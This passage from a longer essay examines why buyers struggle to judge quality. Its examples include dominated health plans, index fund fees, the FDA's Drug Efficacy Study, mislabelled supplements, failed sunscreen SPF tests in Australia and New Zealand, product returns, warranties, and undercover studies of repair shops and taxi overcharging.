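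Real employees face choices like this. According to *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024), several groups of researchers, including Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), have documented that many people choose dominated plans and so overpay for their cover. The paper discusses this alongside a mistake in retirement saving, where many employees miss out on employer contributions they would get if they saved more.

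Dominated plans are fairly common. Liu and Sydnor (2022) estimated in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* that at roughly half of firms offering both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan, the high-deductible plan was financially better across a wide range of possible health needs. The expected saving was typically more than $500 a year, often with no increase in financial risk. These figures describe what employers offered, so they don't show how many employees chose badly.

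Liu and Sydnor suggest that firms may simply pass on to employees the difference in average cost between the plans, which would not require any intent to trick them. People who expect to need a lot of care tend to prefer plans with low deductibles. This makes those plans expensive to run, and their premiums can then rise until the plans are a bad deal even for these people.

The best defence of the low-deductible plan is that some households cannot find $1,000 at short notice. In the example, an employee who took the cheaper plan and saved the difference in premiums, about $67 a month, would have the extra $400 after six months, but a serious illness in January would come before then. The dominated plan might therefore be a reasonable, though expensive, choice for someone with no savings and no way to borrow.

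Experience is unlikely to correct the mistake. Employees with the lower deductible see smaller bills when they go to hospital, while the higher premium comes out of their pay a little at a time. Like the owner of a one-hose air conditioner, they notice the benefit but can't easily see the drawback. To see it, they would have to work out what they would have paid under the other plan that year.

### Index funds with the fees on one page

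An S&P 500 index fund holds shares in about 500 large American companies to copy the return of a published index. These funds therefore earn nearly the same before fees, but their fees vary widely. In 2007, ordinary investors in these funds paid $206 million more in running costs than they would have paid in the cheapest fund without a sales charge, according to *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2010). The fund industry's explanation was that expensive funds come with better advice and customer service.

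Choi and colleagues tested this by removing the service. They asked 730 people to divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four real index funds and paid them according to how their portfolios performed. The researchers didn't tell participants to minimise fees, but putting everything in the cheapest fund would earn them the most. Each of the 391 Harvard staff members would receive any gain their portfolio made in one month, and choosing the best fund instead of the worst was worth $94. The students had a weaker incentive, because only one of them, picked at random, would receive a year's gain.

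Everyone received the funds' prospectuses, which contained the fees. Some also received a single page that listed the fees, explained how to calculate their effect and gave the cost in dollars.

| Group | Fee in the cheapest fund | Average fee if choosing at random | Average fee with prospectuses only | Average fee with the fee sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard staff | $255 | $431 | $456 | $432 |
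| Wharton MBA students | $309 | $443 | $421 | $366 |
| College students | $309 | $443 | $431 | $410 |

With only the prospectuses, the staff did slightly worse than if they had chosen at random. The MBA students achieved 16% of the possible saving over random choice with the prospectuses alone, and 57% when they also had the fee sheet. The college students went from 9% to 25%. Even with the sheet, 81% of the MBA students and about 90% of the other two groups did not put all their money in the cheapest fund.

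The main distraction was past performance. The cheapest fund reported a return of only 1.3% a year since its launch, while another reported 5.9%, but the cheapest had launched when the index stood at 1,047 and the other when it stood at 757. Most of the difference came from the starting dates and was no guide to which fund would do better next. The researchers had deliberately picked funds whose reported returns rose with their fees, which made this a harder test than a random menu. When they gave college students a page highlighting those returns, the average fee rose by $55.

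Another group of staff received a page explaining what an index fund is, including that all S&P 500 funds try to match the same index. Their fees fell by about $15, which could be due to chance. No group received both this page and the fee sheet, although choosing well requires both, because only the fees matter when the funds are nearly identical. Participants who received the fee sheet had the right numbers but may not have known why those numbers should outweigh everything else. Leike's hope for AI assistants that point out flaws depends on the same step, since a person who is shown a flaw must also recognise that it matters.

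General ability did little to help. The college students reported scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, that averaged at the 99th percentile, but those with higher scores did not pay significantly lower fees. Knowledge of investing predicted fees better than SAT scores did. The MBA students were clever too, but most had barely started their courses, so they were not experts as pharmacists are.

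Participants had some idea of how well they had chosen. MBA students who were very confident in their decision paid $356 on average, while those who were not at all confident paid $439. Choi and colleagues point out that sensing a mistake doesn't tell people how to fix it, but it could prompt them to ask someone who knows. Shoppers seldom ask, even when it is free. Five of the six Californian stores that displayed the labels had a pharmacy, and all the pharmacists gave similar answers about generics, stressing that they contain the same ingredients as the brands. Carrera and Villas-Boas estimated that fewer than 5% of customers buying these medicines asked.

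## Medicines, supplements and sunscreens: qualities only a laboratory or trial can show

Pharmacists can buy the cheaper ibuprofen with confidence because researchers have already shown that ibuprofen relieves pain. Taking a medicine is usually a poor way to find out whether it works. Someone who takes a pill for a sore back and feels better a week later cannot tell whether the pill made the pain go away.

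Most back pain fades without treatment. People also tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so they would probably have improved soon anyway. Expecting a pill to help can also reduce pain, which is the placebo effect. To rule out these other explanations for feeling better, a patient would have to live through the same week again without the pill.

### Why recovery is weak evidence

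Suppose that 60 of every 100 people with an illness recover within a week if they take nothing, 65 recover if they take a dummy pill, and 70 recover if they take a real drug. If neither pill ever prevents a recovery, 60 of the 70 who recover on the drug would have recovered untreated, and another five would have recovered on the dummy pill. Only five owe their recovery to the drug's active ingredient. If all 70 believe the ingredient cured them, 65 are wrong. If the ingredient did nothing, 65 patients would still recover and recommend the drug to their friends.

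A doctor sees more patients, but a doctor who gives them all the drug has nobody to compare them with. Even if the doctor gave the drug to 100 patients and the dummy pill to another 100, the dummy group would do at least as well about a quarter of the time by luck. Researchers would need about 1,370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

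A controlled trial supplies the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to take the drug or the dummy pill, so the groups differ only by chance. Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which.

Some drugs hardly need a trial to show that they work. Nobody doubts that a general anaesthetic works, and someone who has treated dozens of headaches with the same painkiller has at least a rough idea of how long a headache lasts without it. Experience is least useful for judging drugs that have small or delayed effects or that prevent something. Someone who takes a daily pill to prevent a heart attack, and doesn't have one, has learned almost nothing about whether the pill works.

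### The Drug Efficacy Study

A 1938 act made manufacturers prove that drugs were safe before selling them across state lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013). In 1962, after the tranquilliser thalidomide had caused deaths and birth defects in Europe, Congress tightened the safety rules and also began requiring "substantial evidence" that drugs worked, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts.

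Congress also told the FDA to apply the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to make a first assessment of more than 3,400 of them, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. The review is an unusually good test of everyday judgment because doctors had been prescribing some of these drugs for more than 20 years.

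The 3,400 products carried more than 16,000 claims about what they treated. By 1984, the FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one claim, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. That leaves about 1,175, or 35%, with no claim the agency had accepted.

The 35% is only a rough estimate of the share of drugs that did nothing. The FDA labelled failed drugs "lacking substantial evidence of effectiveness", which is weaker than showing that they don't work, and some cases were still open in 1984. Some products combined two drugs and failed because the second added nothing useful to the first, so patients who took them could still have benefited. But the 65% that passed is a generous count, because products had nearly five claims each on average and needed only one good claim to pass.

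Even with these allowances, doctors had spent years prescribing many products that nobody could show worked. Their training did not help them the way pharmacists' knowledge did with branded painkillers. A pharmacist only has to know a fact that someone else has established, whereas these doctors were trying to establish one from patients who mostly would have recovered anyway. The manufacturer Upjohn argued in court that the popularity of its combination antibiotics was evidence that they worked, but in *Upjohn v. Finch* (1970) a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not substantial evidence on their own.

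The mistakes took far longer to correct than to make. The FDA issued a final decision on one group of hormone tablets in May 2026, in a case first numbered in 1976. A few other cases remain open, including one on Donnatal, which combines a sedative with an antispasmodic. The agency lets such drugs stay on sale until it decides.

### What it costs to discover a drug and to test it

Unlike a phone, a drug cannot be tested for a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop. In *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2016), DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated the cost of developing an approved drug from confidential data on 106 drugs from ten companies. They included spending on drugs that failed, because only about one in eight drugs that enter human trials is approved.

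| Cost per approved drug, in 2013 dollars | Before human testing | Trials in people | Share spent on trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $430 million | $965 million | 69% |
| Including the cost of capital | $1,098 million | $1,460 million | 57% |

The second row adds the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, at 10.5% a year. This raises the share of early research because companies wait longest for that spending to pay off.

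The totals are uncertain, partly because outsiders can't check confidential data. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost, also including failures and the cost of capital, at $879 million in 2018 dollars, about a third of the earlier figure of almost $2.6 billion.

In both rows of the table, evaluating drugs costs more than generating them if the work before human testing counts as generation and the trials count as evaluation. But much of the early work is also evaluation, because chemists screen large numbers of compounds and then test the promising ones on animals. Counting that work as evaluation would make evaluation's share of the cost even larger.

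The opposite conclusion follows if generating a drug means producing one that works. A company has to run trials on about seven failures for each success, and testing those failures is then part of generation. In DiMasi and colleagues' data, putting one drug through all three phases of trials cost about $339 million. The remaining $1,056 million spent would count as generation, which makes generation about three times as expensive as evaluation.

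Both definitions are reasonable, but they apply to different situations. A company that already has a promising molecule will probably spend more on finding out whether it works than it spent on coming up with it. Someone choosing between developing a new drug and checking another company's finished one would still find checking cheaper. Checking is cheaper still for the FDA, which reviews the results of trials the company pays for.

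Requiring this much evidence also delays some good drugs and keeps others off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had greatly reduced the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Part of his evidence was how demand for new drugs changed after doctors and patients had tried them. Demand is a good measure of quality only if doctors and patients can tell whether a drug works, and the Drug Efficacy Study gives strong reason to doubt that they can. His claim that the law reduced the number of new drugs does not depend on this assumption, so it is harder to dismiss.

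### Supplements: no proof before sale

Leike conceded that buyers struggle to judge nutritional supplements, and American law gives them little help. Under a 1994 act, companies can sell supplements without first showing the FDA that they work. Companies may not claim that a supplement treats a disease, but they can say that it "supports" sleep or immunity.

Supplement buyers can't easily tell whether melatonin helps them sleep, for the same reasons that patients can't judge a drug. They also can't tell how much melatonin is in a gummy. A laboratory can measure the dose without giving the product to anyone, so the dose is far easier to check than the effect.

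In *Quantity of Melatonin and CBD in Melatonin Gummies Sold in the US*, Cohen, Avula and colleagues (2023) tested 25 brands and found that 22 contained melatonin in amounts more than 10% above or below the label. One contained no detectable melatonin, and the rest had between 74% and 347% of the stated dose. Makers may deliberately add extra because melatonin breaks down over time, which could explain a gummy with 120% of the stated dose but is unlikely to explain one with 347%.

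In another 2023 study, Cohen and colleagues tested 57 sports supplements whose labels listed one of five plant ingredients. In 23 of them (40%), the laboratory could not find the ingredient. Only six contained within 10% of the stated amount, and seven contained a drug or other ingredient that the FDA prohibits in supplements. Both studies tested small samples of particular kinds of supplement, so their failure rates may not apply to others, such as vitamin C. But the results are evidence against the idea that repeat customers keep labels accurate. A customer who feels more energetic after taking a capsule can't tell from that whether it contains the plant extract on the label.

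Even if labels were accurate, they would only show buyers how much melatonin a gummy contains. Buyers would still need a trial to know whether it helps.

### CHOICE's sunscreen tests

Australia regulates sunscreen more strictly than the United States regulates supplements, and requires every brand to have test results that support its sun protection factor (SPF). Laboratories measure SPF by shining artificial sunlight on small patches of volunteers' backs, some bare and some covered with sunscreen, and checking for redness the next day.

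SPF = smallest dose that reddens protected skin / smallest dose that reddens bare skin

If bare skin reddens after one unit of ultraviolet light and protected skin after 50, the SPF is 50. Laboratories average the results from at least ten people. An SPF 50 sunscreen lets through about 2% of the rays that cause sunburn, while an SPF 25 sunscreen lets through 4%.

In June 2025 the consumer group CHOICE published *We tested the SPF claims of 20 sunscreens. 16 failed*, which covered popular products all labelled SPF 50 or 50+. Seven of the 16 failures scored in the 20s, four in the 30s and four in the 40s. The other, Ultra Violette's Lean Screen, scored 4.

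The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medicines regulator, counts 18 failures in the same data in *Seeking feedback on improvements to the regulation of sunscreens in Australia* (2026). Its count almost certainly differs from CHOICE's because CHOICE allowed a margin for error. A sunscreen must score at least 60 to be labelled 50+, but according to *How we test sunscreen*, CHOICE passed any product within 20% of the required score. Two products labelled 50+ scored 51 and 52, so they passed only because of the margin.

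Several makers replied with test results of their own, which were two or more times as high for most of the products below.

| Sunscreen | Maker's result | CHOICE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra Violette Lean Screen | 64 | 4 |
| Bondi Sands Zinc Mineral | 74 | 26 |
| Woolworths Everyday | 68 | 27 |
| Bondi Sands Fragrance Free | 73 | 32 |
| Invisible Zinc Face + Body | 63 | 38 |

Ultra Violette suggested that the laboratory had mixed up its samples, and said that a cream with 22.75% zinc oxide could not possibly score 4. CHOICE then sent a different batch to a laboratory in Germany, which got 5. The company objected that the second test used fewer people. SBS's *Australia's sunscreen showdown* reports that the company also had CHOICE's first batch retested, with a result of 61.7.

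The company also argued that its customers would have noticed a bad sunscreen. It had sold Lean Screen for five years in 29 countries without receiving "a single substantiated claim of sunburn", and it said that an SPF of 4 would have led to hundreds. Sun Bum used the same defence for a sunscreen that scored 40.

The lack of complaints is weak evidence against a score of 40 or even 26, because people who burn can blame themselves for missing a patch or staying out too long, and those who don't burn may have sat in the shade. It is better evidence against a score of 4, because skin that burns in 10 minutes without sunscreen would then burn in about 40, and some customers ought to have noticed. Perhaps many wore Lean Screen under make-up on days they spent mostly indoors. The lack of complaints still turned out to be a poor guide. In August 2025 Ultra Violette withdrew the product after collecting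 eight test results, which were 4, 10, 21, 26, 33, 60, 61 and 64.

### What the regulator had checked

Before CHOICE's tests, the regulator, the TGA, had not seen the evidence for most of these labels. Australia treats sunscreens as "listed" medicines, so the seller certifies that the product meets the rules, and the TGA checks only some products after they go on sale. Sellers must keep their SPF test results, but they don't have to submit them or name the laboratory unless the TGA asks.

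The TGA explains that listed medicines can generally claim to help only with mild conditions that an average consumer can accurately assess. Sunscreens of SPF 30 or more are an exception, and can claim to reduce the risk of some skin cancers. The exception has a sensible public health reason, but it means that a system designed for products people can judge also covers one whose main benefit they can't. Skin cancer can appear decades after a sunscreen fails, when the person has no way to tell which product was at fault.

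The investigation into Lean Screen soon spread to other brands, because their makers had bought the same base formula from the manufacturer Wild Child Laboratories. The TGA reported that preliminary tests suggested the base was unlikely to exceed SPF 21. It listed 21 products made with the base, one only for export. By December 2025, the TGA had cancelled two of the products' entries on the official register, and the sellers had cancelled the other 19. A shopper who switched from Lean Screen to another of these brands would have bought a sunscreen with much the same formula.

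The TGA also inspected Wild Child's factory in September 2025. Inspectors found minor faults but none that could explain the low scores, and the company showed that it had followed the registered recipes. So the factory had apparently made the sunscreen correctly, but it still did not do what the label promised. An inspection can establish that a product matches its formula, but finding out whether the formula works requires a test on skin or a good substitute for one.

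### Doubts about the laboratories

Hui, Kopel and Carbonell found in *Princeton Consumer Research lab tested all eight sunscreens that failed SPF claims* (2025) that at least eight of the 16 sunscreens that failed CHOICE's tests had relied on Princeton Consumer Research, a laboratory based in Britain, for their SPF results. Two of the four that passed had also relied on Princeton, which had given them much higher scores than CHOICE's laboratory did.

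Its results were also strangely uniform. In one test of a Cancer Council sunscreen, nine of the ten volunteers had exactly the same SPF, and in three other tests, eight did. Mathias Rohr, of the German institute that retested Lean Screen for CHOICE, said he had never seen such uniform results from tests on people. Rohr had an interest in the dispute, but two experts who had no part in CHOICE's testing agreed that the lack of variation was a warning sign.

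The identical values may have an innocent explanation, because laboratories raise the dose of light in fixed steps and volunteers with slightly different skin can end up with the same number. A statistician who examined the data said this kind of test could produce identical values more often than people might expect. He saw no obvious manipulation but still found the pattern odd. Princeton's technical director, Barrie Drewitt, called the uniformity "uncommon" but "not inherently implausible", and said the laboratory's methods and data were robust.

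The TGA says it has "significant concerns" about Princeton's reliability and that it wrote to the laboratory and received no answer. It says it will generally give less weight to results it has such concerns about, but it has not accused Princeton of fabricating anything.

Replacing one laboratory would not fix the whole problem. Invisible Zinc had its sunscreen tested in Australia rather than by Princeton, and CHOICE's result was still 25 points lower. The TGA accepts that scores vary partly because people's skin differs and because testers judge the redness by eye. This variation grows with the SPF, so a label of 50+ is harder to verify than one of 15. Most SPF laboratories also lack accreditation to the main international standard for testing laboratories.

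Noisy tests give sellers an advantage even when every laboratory is honest. Three of Lean Screen's eight results were 60 or more, high enough for a 50+ label. If each new test were equally likely to give any of those eight results, a seller would have a 76% chance of getting a high enough one within three tests. This is only an illustration and does not imply that Ultra Violette did so. But a seller chooses the laboratory and normally shows the regulator only a result that supports the label. A laboratory that gives higher scores, for whatever reason, will tend to attract customers.

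CHOICE's figures come from the same noisy method, so a score of 40 doesn't rule out a true value of 50. But noise alone would push some results up and others down, and nearly all of CHOICE's were low. Consumer NZ, New Zealand's equivalent of CHOICE, also found scores in the 40s for the same Nivea and Sun Bum sunscreens in 2021. In Britain, by contrast, 13 of the 15 sunscreens that Which? tested in 2025 passed, but some of them were labelled SPF 30, which is an easier target.

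### Reforms and new tests in 2026

The TGA no longer considers individual investigations a workable long-term answer because they are too slow and expensive. Between March and May 2026 it consulted on rule changes and received 119 submissions (TGA, *Improvements to the regulation of sunscreens in Australia*, 2026). In October it published proposals to strengthen testing requirements, set quality standards for certain ingredients and limit the SPF claims of cosmetics. It left changes to SPF labels for another round of consultation (Xinhua, *Australia moves to tighten sunscreen rules amid concerns over SPF claims*, 2026). A consumer group replied that Australia still needs routine testing with public results (Cowling, *Sunscreen proposals attract applause and scrutiny*, 2026).

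One possible improvement is to stop testing on people. In a method that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, a robot spreads sunscreen on plastic plates and an instrument measures how much ultraviolet light gets through. This is cheaper and faster, so makers could test every batch instead of relying on one result from when they developed the formula. The TGA is setting up the method in its own laboratory, but the method can't yet measure water resistance, and few laboratories offer it.

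It is also unclear what to check the new method against. Its developers have mainly tried to show that its results agree with those from human volunteers, but the TGA points out that human results vary so much between laboratories that agreeing with them may not be the best sign of a good test. A method that disagrees with past results could be worse or better, and telling which requires other evidence of how well the sunscreen protects skin.

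Tests in New Zealand suggest that publishing the names of sunscreens that fail has not been enough to end the failures. Consumer NZ reported in October 2026 that seven of ten sunscreens missed their SPF claims (News Wire, *Seven of ten sunscreens sold in New Zealand fail their SPF label*, 2026). Six of the seven still scored at least 30, but the other, a Coola lotion labelled SPF 50, scored 14. The cheapest of the ten passed. Consumer NZ first tested each sunscreen on five people and ran the full ten-person test only on those that fell short, so the three passes rest on less evidence than the seven failures.

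The makers' replies were much like those in Australia. Natio said that three laboratories had confirmed its claim but that it could not release their reports. The distributor of Invisible Zinc provided a 2021 report from the same laboratory that Consumer NZ had used, and said the formula had not changed. Small panels could explain some of the difference between the two results. Consumer NZ also noted that a company may have tested a carefully prepared development sample rather than the sunscreen it later made in bulk. New Zealand law has required sunscreens to meet the joint Australian and New Zealand standard since 2022 but does not specify how often companies must retest them.

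From 2017 to 2022, 27 of the 69 products Consumer NZ tested (39%) met their claims. In 2026 three of ten did, which is no better, although the products differ and ten is a small sample. Consumer NZ tested so few because each test costs about $7,000. Marine Blue, which failed in 2026, had scored 26.4 in 2019. Pharmac, the agency that funds New Zealand's medicines, subsidises Marine Blue for people whose medical conditions make them severely sensitive to light, and relies on the supplier for evidence that it works.

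## Returned goods and hired repairs: what buyers learn after paying

Someone who buys the wrong shoes is much better off than someone who buys a weak sunscreen. Shoes that pinch start to hurt within minutes, and most shops will take them back. A buyer who can return shoes only has to recognise a bad fit after putting them on, rather than judge the fit from a photograph.

Returns can make up for being unable to judge a product before buying it. If a share *p* of the shoes on sale would fit, a shopper who orders at random and sends back every pair that doesn't fit needs 1/*p* orders on average. When one pair in three fits, that means an average of three orders and two returns. The shopper ends up with shoes that fit as well as if they had been able to judge the fit from a photograph.

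Returning a product takes the shopper time, and retailers pay much of the remaining cost. *Shedding Some Light on the Reverse Part of E-commerce* (Asdecker and Karl, 2022) cites an average processing cost of €10 per returned item in Germany, from its review of earlier research.

### How much people send back, and why

American retailers estimated that customers would return 15.8% of their 2025 sales by value, and 19.3% of online sales, according to *Consumers Expected to Return Nearly $850 Billion in Merchandise in 2025* (2025) from NRF, their trade association. In Germany, shoppers sent back 24.2% of online purchases in 2021, mostly clothes, according to a University of Bamberg study cited in Trans.info's *German online shoppers return more items than European counterparts*.

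Return rates depend on what researchers count. If someone orders a shirt in three sizes and keeps one, the return rate is 67% by item but 100% by parcel. One German fashion study that Asdecker and Karl cite found 52.1% by item and 63.3% by parcel. Return rates are usually much lower for electronics than for clothes. One study of an online retailer found a rate of 8.3% for the product group that includes electronics.

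In KPMG (2025), German online shoppers said they return things because of quality defects (73.8%), the wrong size (72.6%), damage (71.2%), an inaccurate description or picture (60.4%) and deliberate double orders (46.2%). People could give several reasons, so these figures don't show what share of returns each reason explains. Defects may be a much smaller share than the ranking suggests. Only a little over 10% of online shoppers in the European Union reported receiving wrong or damaged goods in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in Ecommerce News.

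Return rates overstate how often people choose badly, because some buyers order two sizes and plan to send one back. Fraud, including returns of empty boxes and counterfeits, also inflates the rates, and NRF puts it at 9% of returns. But return rates leave out bad products that their owners think are fine, such as an inefficient air conditioner with a 4.7-star rating.

### Returned devices with no fault

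Retailers often test a returned device and find nothing wrong with it, a result the trade calls "no fault found". The buyer may have failed to connect it to the wifi, found the menus annoying or regretted spending the money. People who prefer a player with 21 features in the shop but a simpler one after using it would also return devices that work.

Good figures for electronics are scarce, partly because many firms keep return data confidential. Across all products, Asdecker and Karl cite a German survey in which retailers could resell 70% of returned goods as new. In a case study of one online retailer, 70% were also in as-new condition, and another 5% went back to the supplier for technical checks. Clothes make up much of the total, so the share for electronics could be quite different. In the German survey, electronics and do-it-yourself goods cost €15 per item to process, compared with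 €5 for fashion, presumably in part because someone has to test the devices.

A device can pass the shop's test and still be badly designed or have a fault that appears only when it gets hot or after four hours of use. In that case, the owner has judged it more accurately than the technician, and the next customer may get the same faulty device.

### Whether reviews reduce returns

Researchers can use product returns to test reviews without relying on laboratory ratings. If reviews tell shoppers what they will get, shoppers should return fewer purchases. Sahoo, Dellarocas and Srinivasan (2018), in *The Impact of Online Product Reviews on Product Returns*, examined this with records from a North American retailer that sells several brands online and in shops. Customers in the data viewed products about 1.3 million times, made 61,954 purchases and returned 9,846 of them, or 16%, according to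 the study's online appendix. In an earlier version, Sahoo and colleagues (2016) concluded that reviews helped shoppers make better decisions, which led to fewer returns.

*To Keep or Not to Keep*, a study of several years of electronics and furniture sales at a large online retailer, found that when a product's reviews were more positive than its long-term average, more people bought it but more also sent it back. The reviews probably raised expectations that the product then failed to meet. Returns therefore correct some of the damage from inflated ratings, at least when buyers are disappointed early enough to send the product back.

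Both results fit the view that reviews are informative, which Simonson defended against the Consumer Reports comparison. But they cover only what buyers notice in the first few weeks.

### Why only a good maker can afford a long warranty

A warranty covers faults that take longer to appear. Buyers can also learn something about a product's quality from its warranty before they pay, because a warranty costs more to offer on a bad product than on a good one.

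Suppose two makers sell washing machines that look identical, but 5% of one maker's machines and 30% of the other's break down within three years. Each repair costs $300. Buyers know these figures but not which maker's machines are more reliable. If each maker supplies half the machines on sale, a buyer expects an average repair bill of 17.5% of $300, or $52.50, and would pay $50 extra for a three-year warranty.

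| | Reliable machine | Unreliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that break within three years | 5% | 30% |
| Average cost of the warranty to the maker | $15 | $90 |
| Extra price the maker can charge | $50 | $50 |
| Maker's gain or loss per machine | +$35 | −$40 |

If the warranty adds between $15 and $90 to the price, only the maker of the reliable machine gains by offering it. Buyers can then infer that a machine without a warranty is probably unreliable, even if they know nothing about motors or bearings. The maker knows how good its machine is, and the warranty gives the maker a reason to reveal this truthfully.

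A warranty separates reliable makers from unreliable ones only if owners make claims. If only half the owners of broken machines claim, the warranty costs the unreliable maker $45 per machine instead of $90, and offering it for an extra $50 becomes profitable. Both makers then offer it, and buyers can no longer use it to judge quality. If owners never notice a flaw, they make no claims for it, and the worst maker can promise as much as the best. Ultra Violette could have offered a refund to anyone who proved that its sunscreen was weak, and the offer would have cost it little until somebody paid for a laboratory test. A warranty is also worthless if the seller expects to close before the claims arrive.

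### When the threat of losing customers works

Repeat purchases discipline sellers without any written promise. A garage that cheats a customer risks losing that customer's future business, but only if the customer finds out. Let *G* be the extra profit from cheating once, *F* the profit from the customer's future visits and *d* the chance that the customer discovers the cheating and leaves. Cheating pays if

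*G* > *d* × *F*

Suppose a garage brings in $150 from an unnecessary repair but loses $500 in future profit if a loyal customer catches it and leaves. The garage earns more by being honest only if the customer would catch more than 30% of such repairs. If the customer catches one in ten, each unnecessary repair brings in $150 against an expected loss of $50. Reviews can increase that loss because other customers read them, though reputations can take years to reflect a change in quality.

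Returns, warranties and lost business correct mistakes under similar conditions. The flaw has to appear before the return period or warranty ends. The buyer has to trace it to the product rather than blame the weather or their own carelessness. The harm also has to be the kind that a refund or a better choice next time can undo.

| Product | Does the flaw show in time? | Does the buyer blame the product? | Can a refund undo the harm? |
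|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes that pinch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone battery that wears out early | Often too late | Not always | Mostly |
| One-hose air conditioner | On the first hot day | Rarely | Mostly |
| Weak sunscreen | Sometimes | Often not | No |
| Car seat that protects poorly | Only in a crash | Perhaps not | No |

A company that withdraws a faulty AI model after release relies on these conditions as well.

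### Repairs: paying the person who makes the diagnosis

Repairs often fail the second condition because a customer whose car runs again sees no reason to complain, even if the repair was unnecessary, as with the replaced engine. The mechanic who diagnoses the car is also paid for the repair.

Economists distinguish three ways to cheat such a customer. A mechanic overprovides by replacing a whole cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, underprovides by replacing only the gasket when the cooler is broken, and overcharges by replacing the gasket but billing for a cooler. Customers have a fair chance of noticing underprovision, because the car will soon fail again, but they usually need an expert to detect the other two.

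Researchers have measured all three by sending undercover customers to sellers with a problem that the researchers already know how to solve. In an Austrian experiment, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took identical computers to 61 repair shops. They had damaged one memory module in each computer, which produced a clear error message that any competent technician could trace to the fault. Every customer asked for a bill, but some added that they needed it for their insurance.

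Repair customers who mentioned insurance paid €128.68 on average, 83% more than the €70.17 paid by those who did not, according to a University of Cologne press release, *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016). Most of the difference was in billed working time. Among shops that listed their hours, the average billed time rose from 33 minutes to 61 when customers mentioned insurance. Five of the shops that heard about insurance also made useless extra repairs, and their bills averaged about €200.

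All but three shops returned a working computer, so customers in both groups would have been satisfied with the repair itself. The university's IT department had to inspect the machines to find out what the shops had done. When the researchers later surveyed 15 repair shops, most said that insured customers pay more because they care less about the cost. Apparently, the shops were more honest when they expected the customer to check the bill closely.

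### Garages that missed faults and invented others

Henry Schneider (2012) made 91 undercover visits to American garages in a car with a loose battery cable, too little coolant and a missing tail-light. Each time, he asked for a thorough inspection, a recommendation and a price. According to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), mechanics missed at least one of the planted faults in about 80% of cases, and about 30% of cases involved completely unnecessary repairs. A later review, *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), reports that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The two figures for unnecessary repairs may differ because the first is a share of visits and the second is a share of repairs.

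The missed faults look more like carelessness than fraud, because a mechanic who overlooks a missing tail-light also loses the chance to charge for replacing it. Even so, a driver would have left most of these garages with a car that still needed work.

Schneider also tested whether the prospect of repeat business made mechanics more honest. On some visits he gave a nearby address and said he wanted a regular garage. On others he said he was moving away, and left packing boxes visible in the back of the car. Garages charged $37.70 for the diagnosis when he seemed likely to return and $59.75 when he seemed to be leaving. But the diagnosis was no better when he seemed likely to return, and the recommended repairs and their prices did not differ. This is roughly what the formula above predicts, since customers can easily compare fees but seldom discover a bad diagnosis, so the garages competed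 for their loyalty on the fee.

### Taxi drivers and what passengers know

In Athens, Balafoutas and colleagues (2013) varied what the customer seemed to know. Researchers made 348 taxi rides in groups of three, leaving the same stand for the same destination within minutes of each other. One acted as a local and named only the destination. Another said in Greek that they didn't know the city, and the last said the same in English. Each carried a GPS logger that recorded the route, so the researchers could calculate the correct fare.

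Drivers took both kinds of newcomer on longer detours than locals, adding roughly 5% to the distance and less than €1 to the fare. They overcharged the English speakers on 23% of rides and the Greek speakers on 6%, by about €3, or 25%. Greek newcomers would probably have known the fare rules, which are the same across Greece, but not the streets. Foreigners probably knew neither. So the drivers who cheated seem to have done so mainly where they thought the passenger couldn't check, although Kerschbamer and Sutter admit that some may have been more willing to cheat foreigners.

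Drivers were honest about the fare on 77% of rides with foreigners, whom they would probably never see again. We can learn little from this about passengers' judgment, because many people who pay a fair price were lucky to get an honest driver.

In a second Athens experiment with 400 rides, all the passengers said they were new to the city and asked for a receipt. Drivers overcharged 37% of those who added that their employer would pay, compared with 20% of the rest, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. Any passenger with a map on their phone can now check the route during the ride, so buyers can now observe at least one former credence quality.

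### Which remedies worked

A large laboratory experiment (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compared two of the main remedies. Liability requires the seller to provide something good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Verifiability lets the buyer see what the seller provided, so the seller can't bill for anything else. A mechanic who shows a customer the old parts offers a weak form of verifiability, since the parts could have come from another car.

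The 936 participants played buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. Sellers set prices for a cheap service and an expensive one, and each buyer decided whether to trade. Then only the seller learned which service the buyer needed.

| Rule | Possible trades that took place | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% |

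Liability worked very well, but verifiability hardly helped, although in theory it should have been enough. A mechanic who earns the same profit from a gasket as from a cooler gains nothing by recommending the wrong one, and buyers who can see both prices and parts should insist on such pricing. But in a follow-up experiment, fewer than a quarter of sellers simply maximised their own earnings. Some were generous, while others were envious or spiteful enough to give buyers the wrong service even when they gained nothing from it.

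A buyer who can see what the seller did still can't tell whether it was needed. Making the seller liable for failed repairs requires less of the buyer, who only has to notice that the problem remains. The seller can still overcharge or do unnecessary work, but the buyer doesn't pay for a repair that fails.

Liability is harder to enforce outside the laboratory. A car that breaks down three weeks after a repair may have done so for an unrelated reason, or because the owner neglected it. A patient knows whether a headache has gone but can't prove it to a court. The laboratory result does not seem to be limited to students, though. When 96 car mechanics played the sellers, liability again helped but verifiability did not. The mechanics were also more likely than students to provide unnecessary services, at least in the early rounds.

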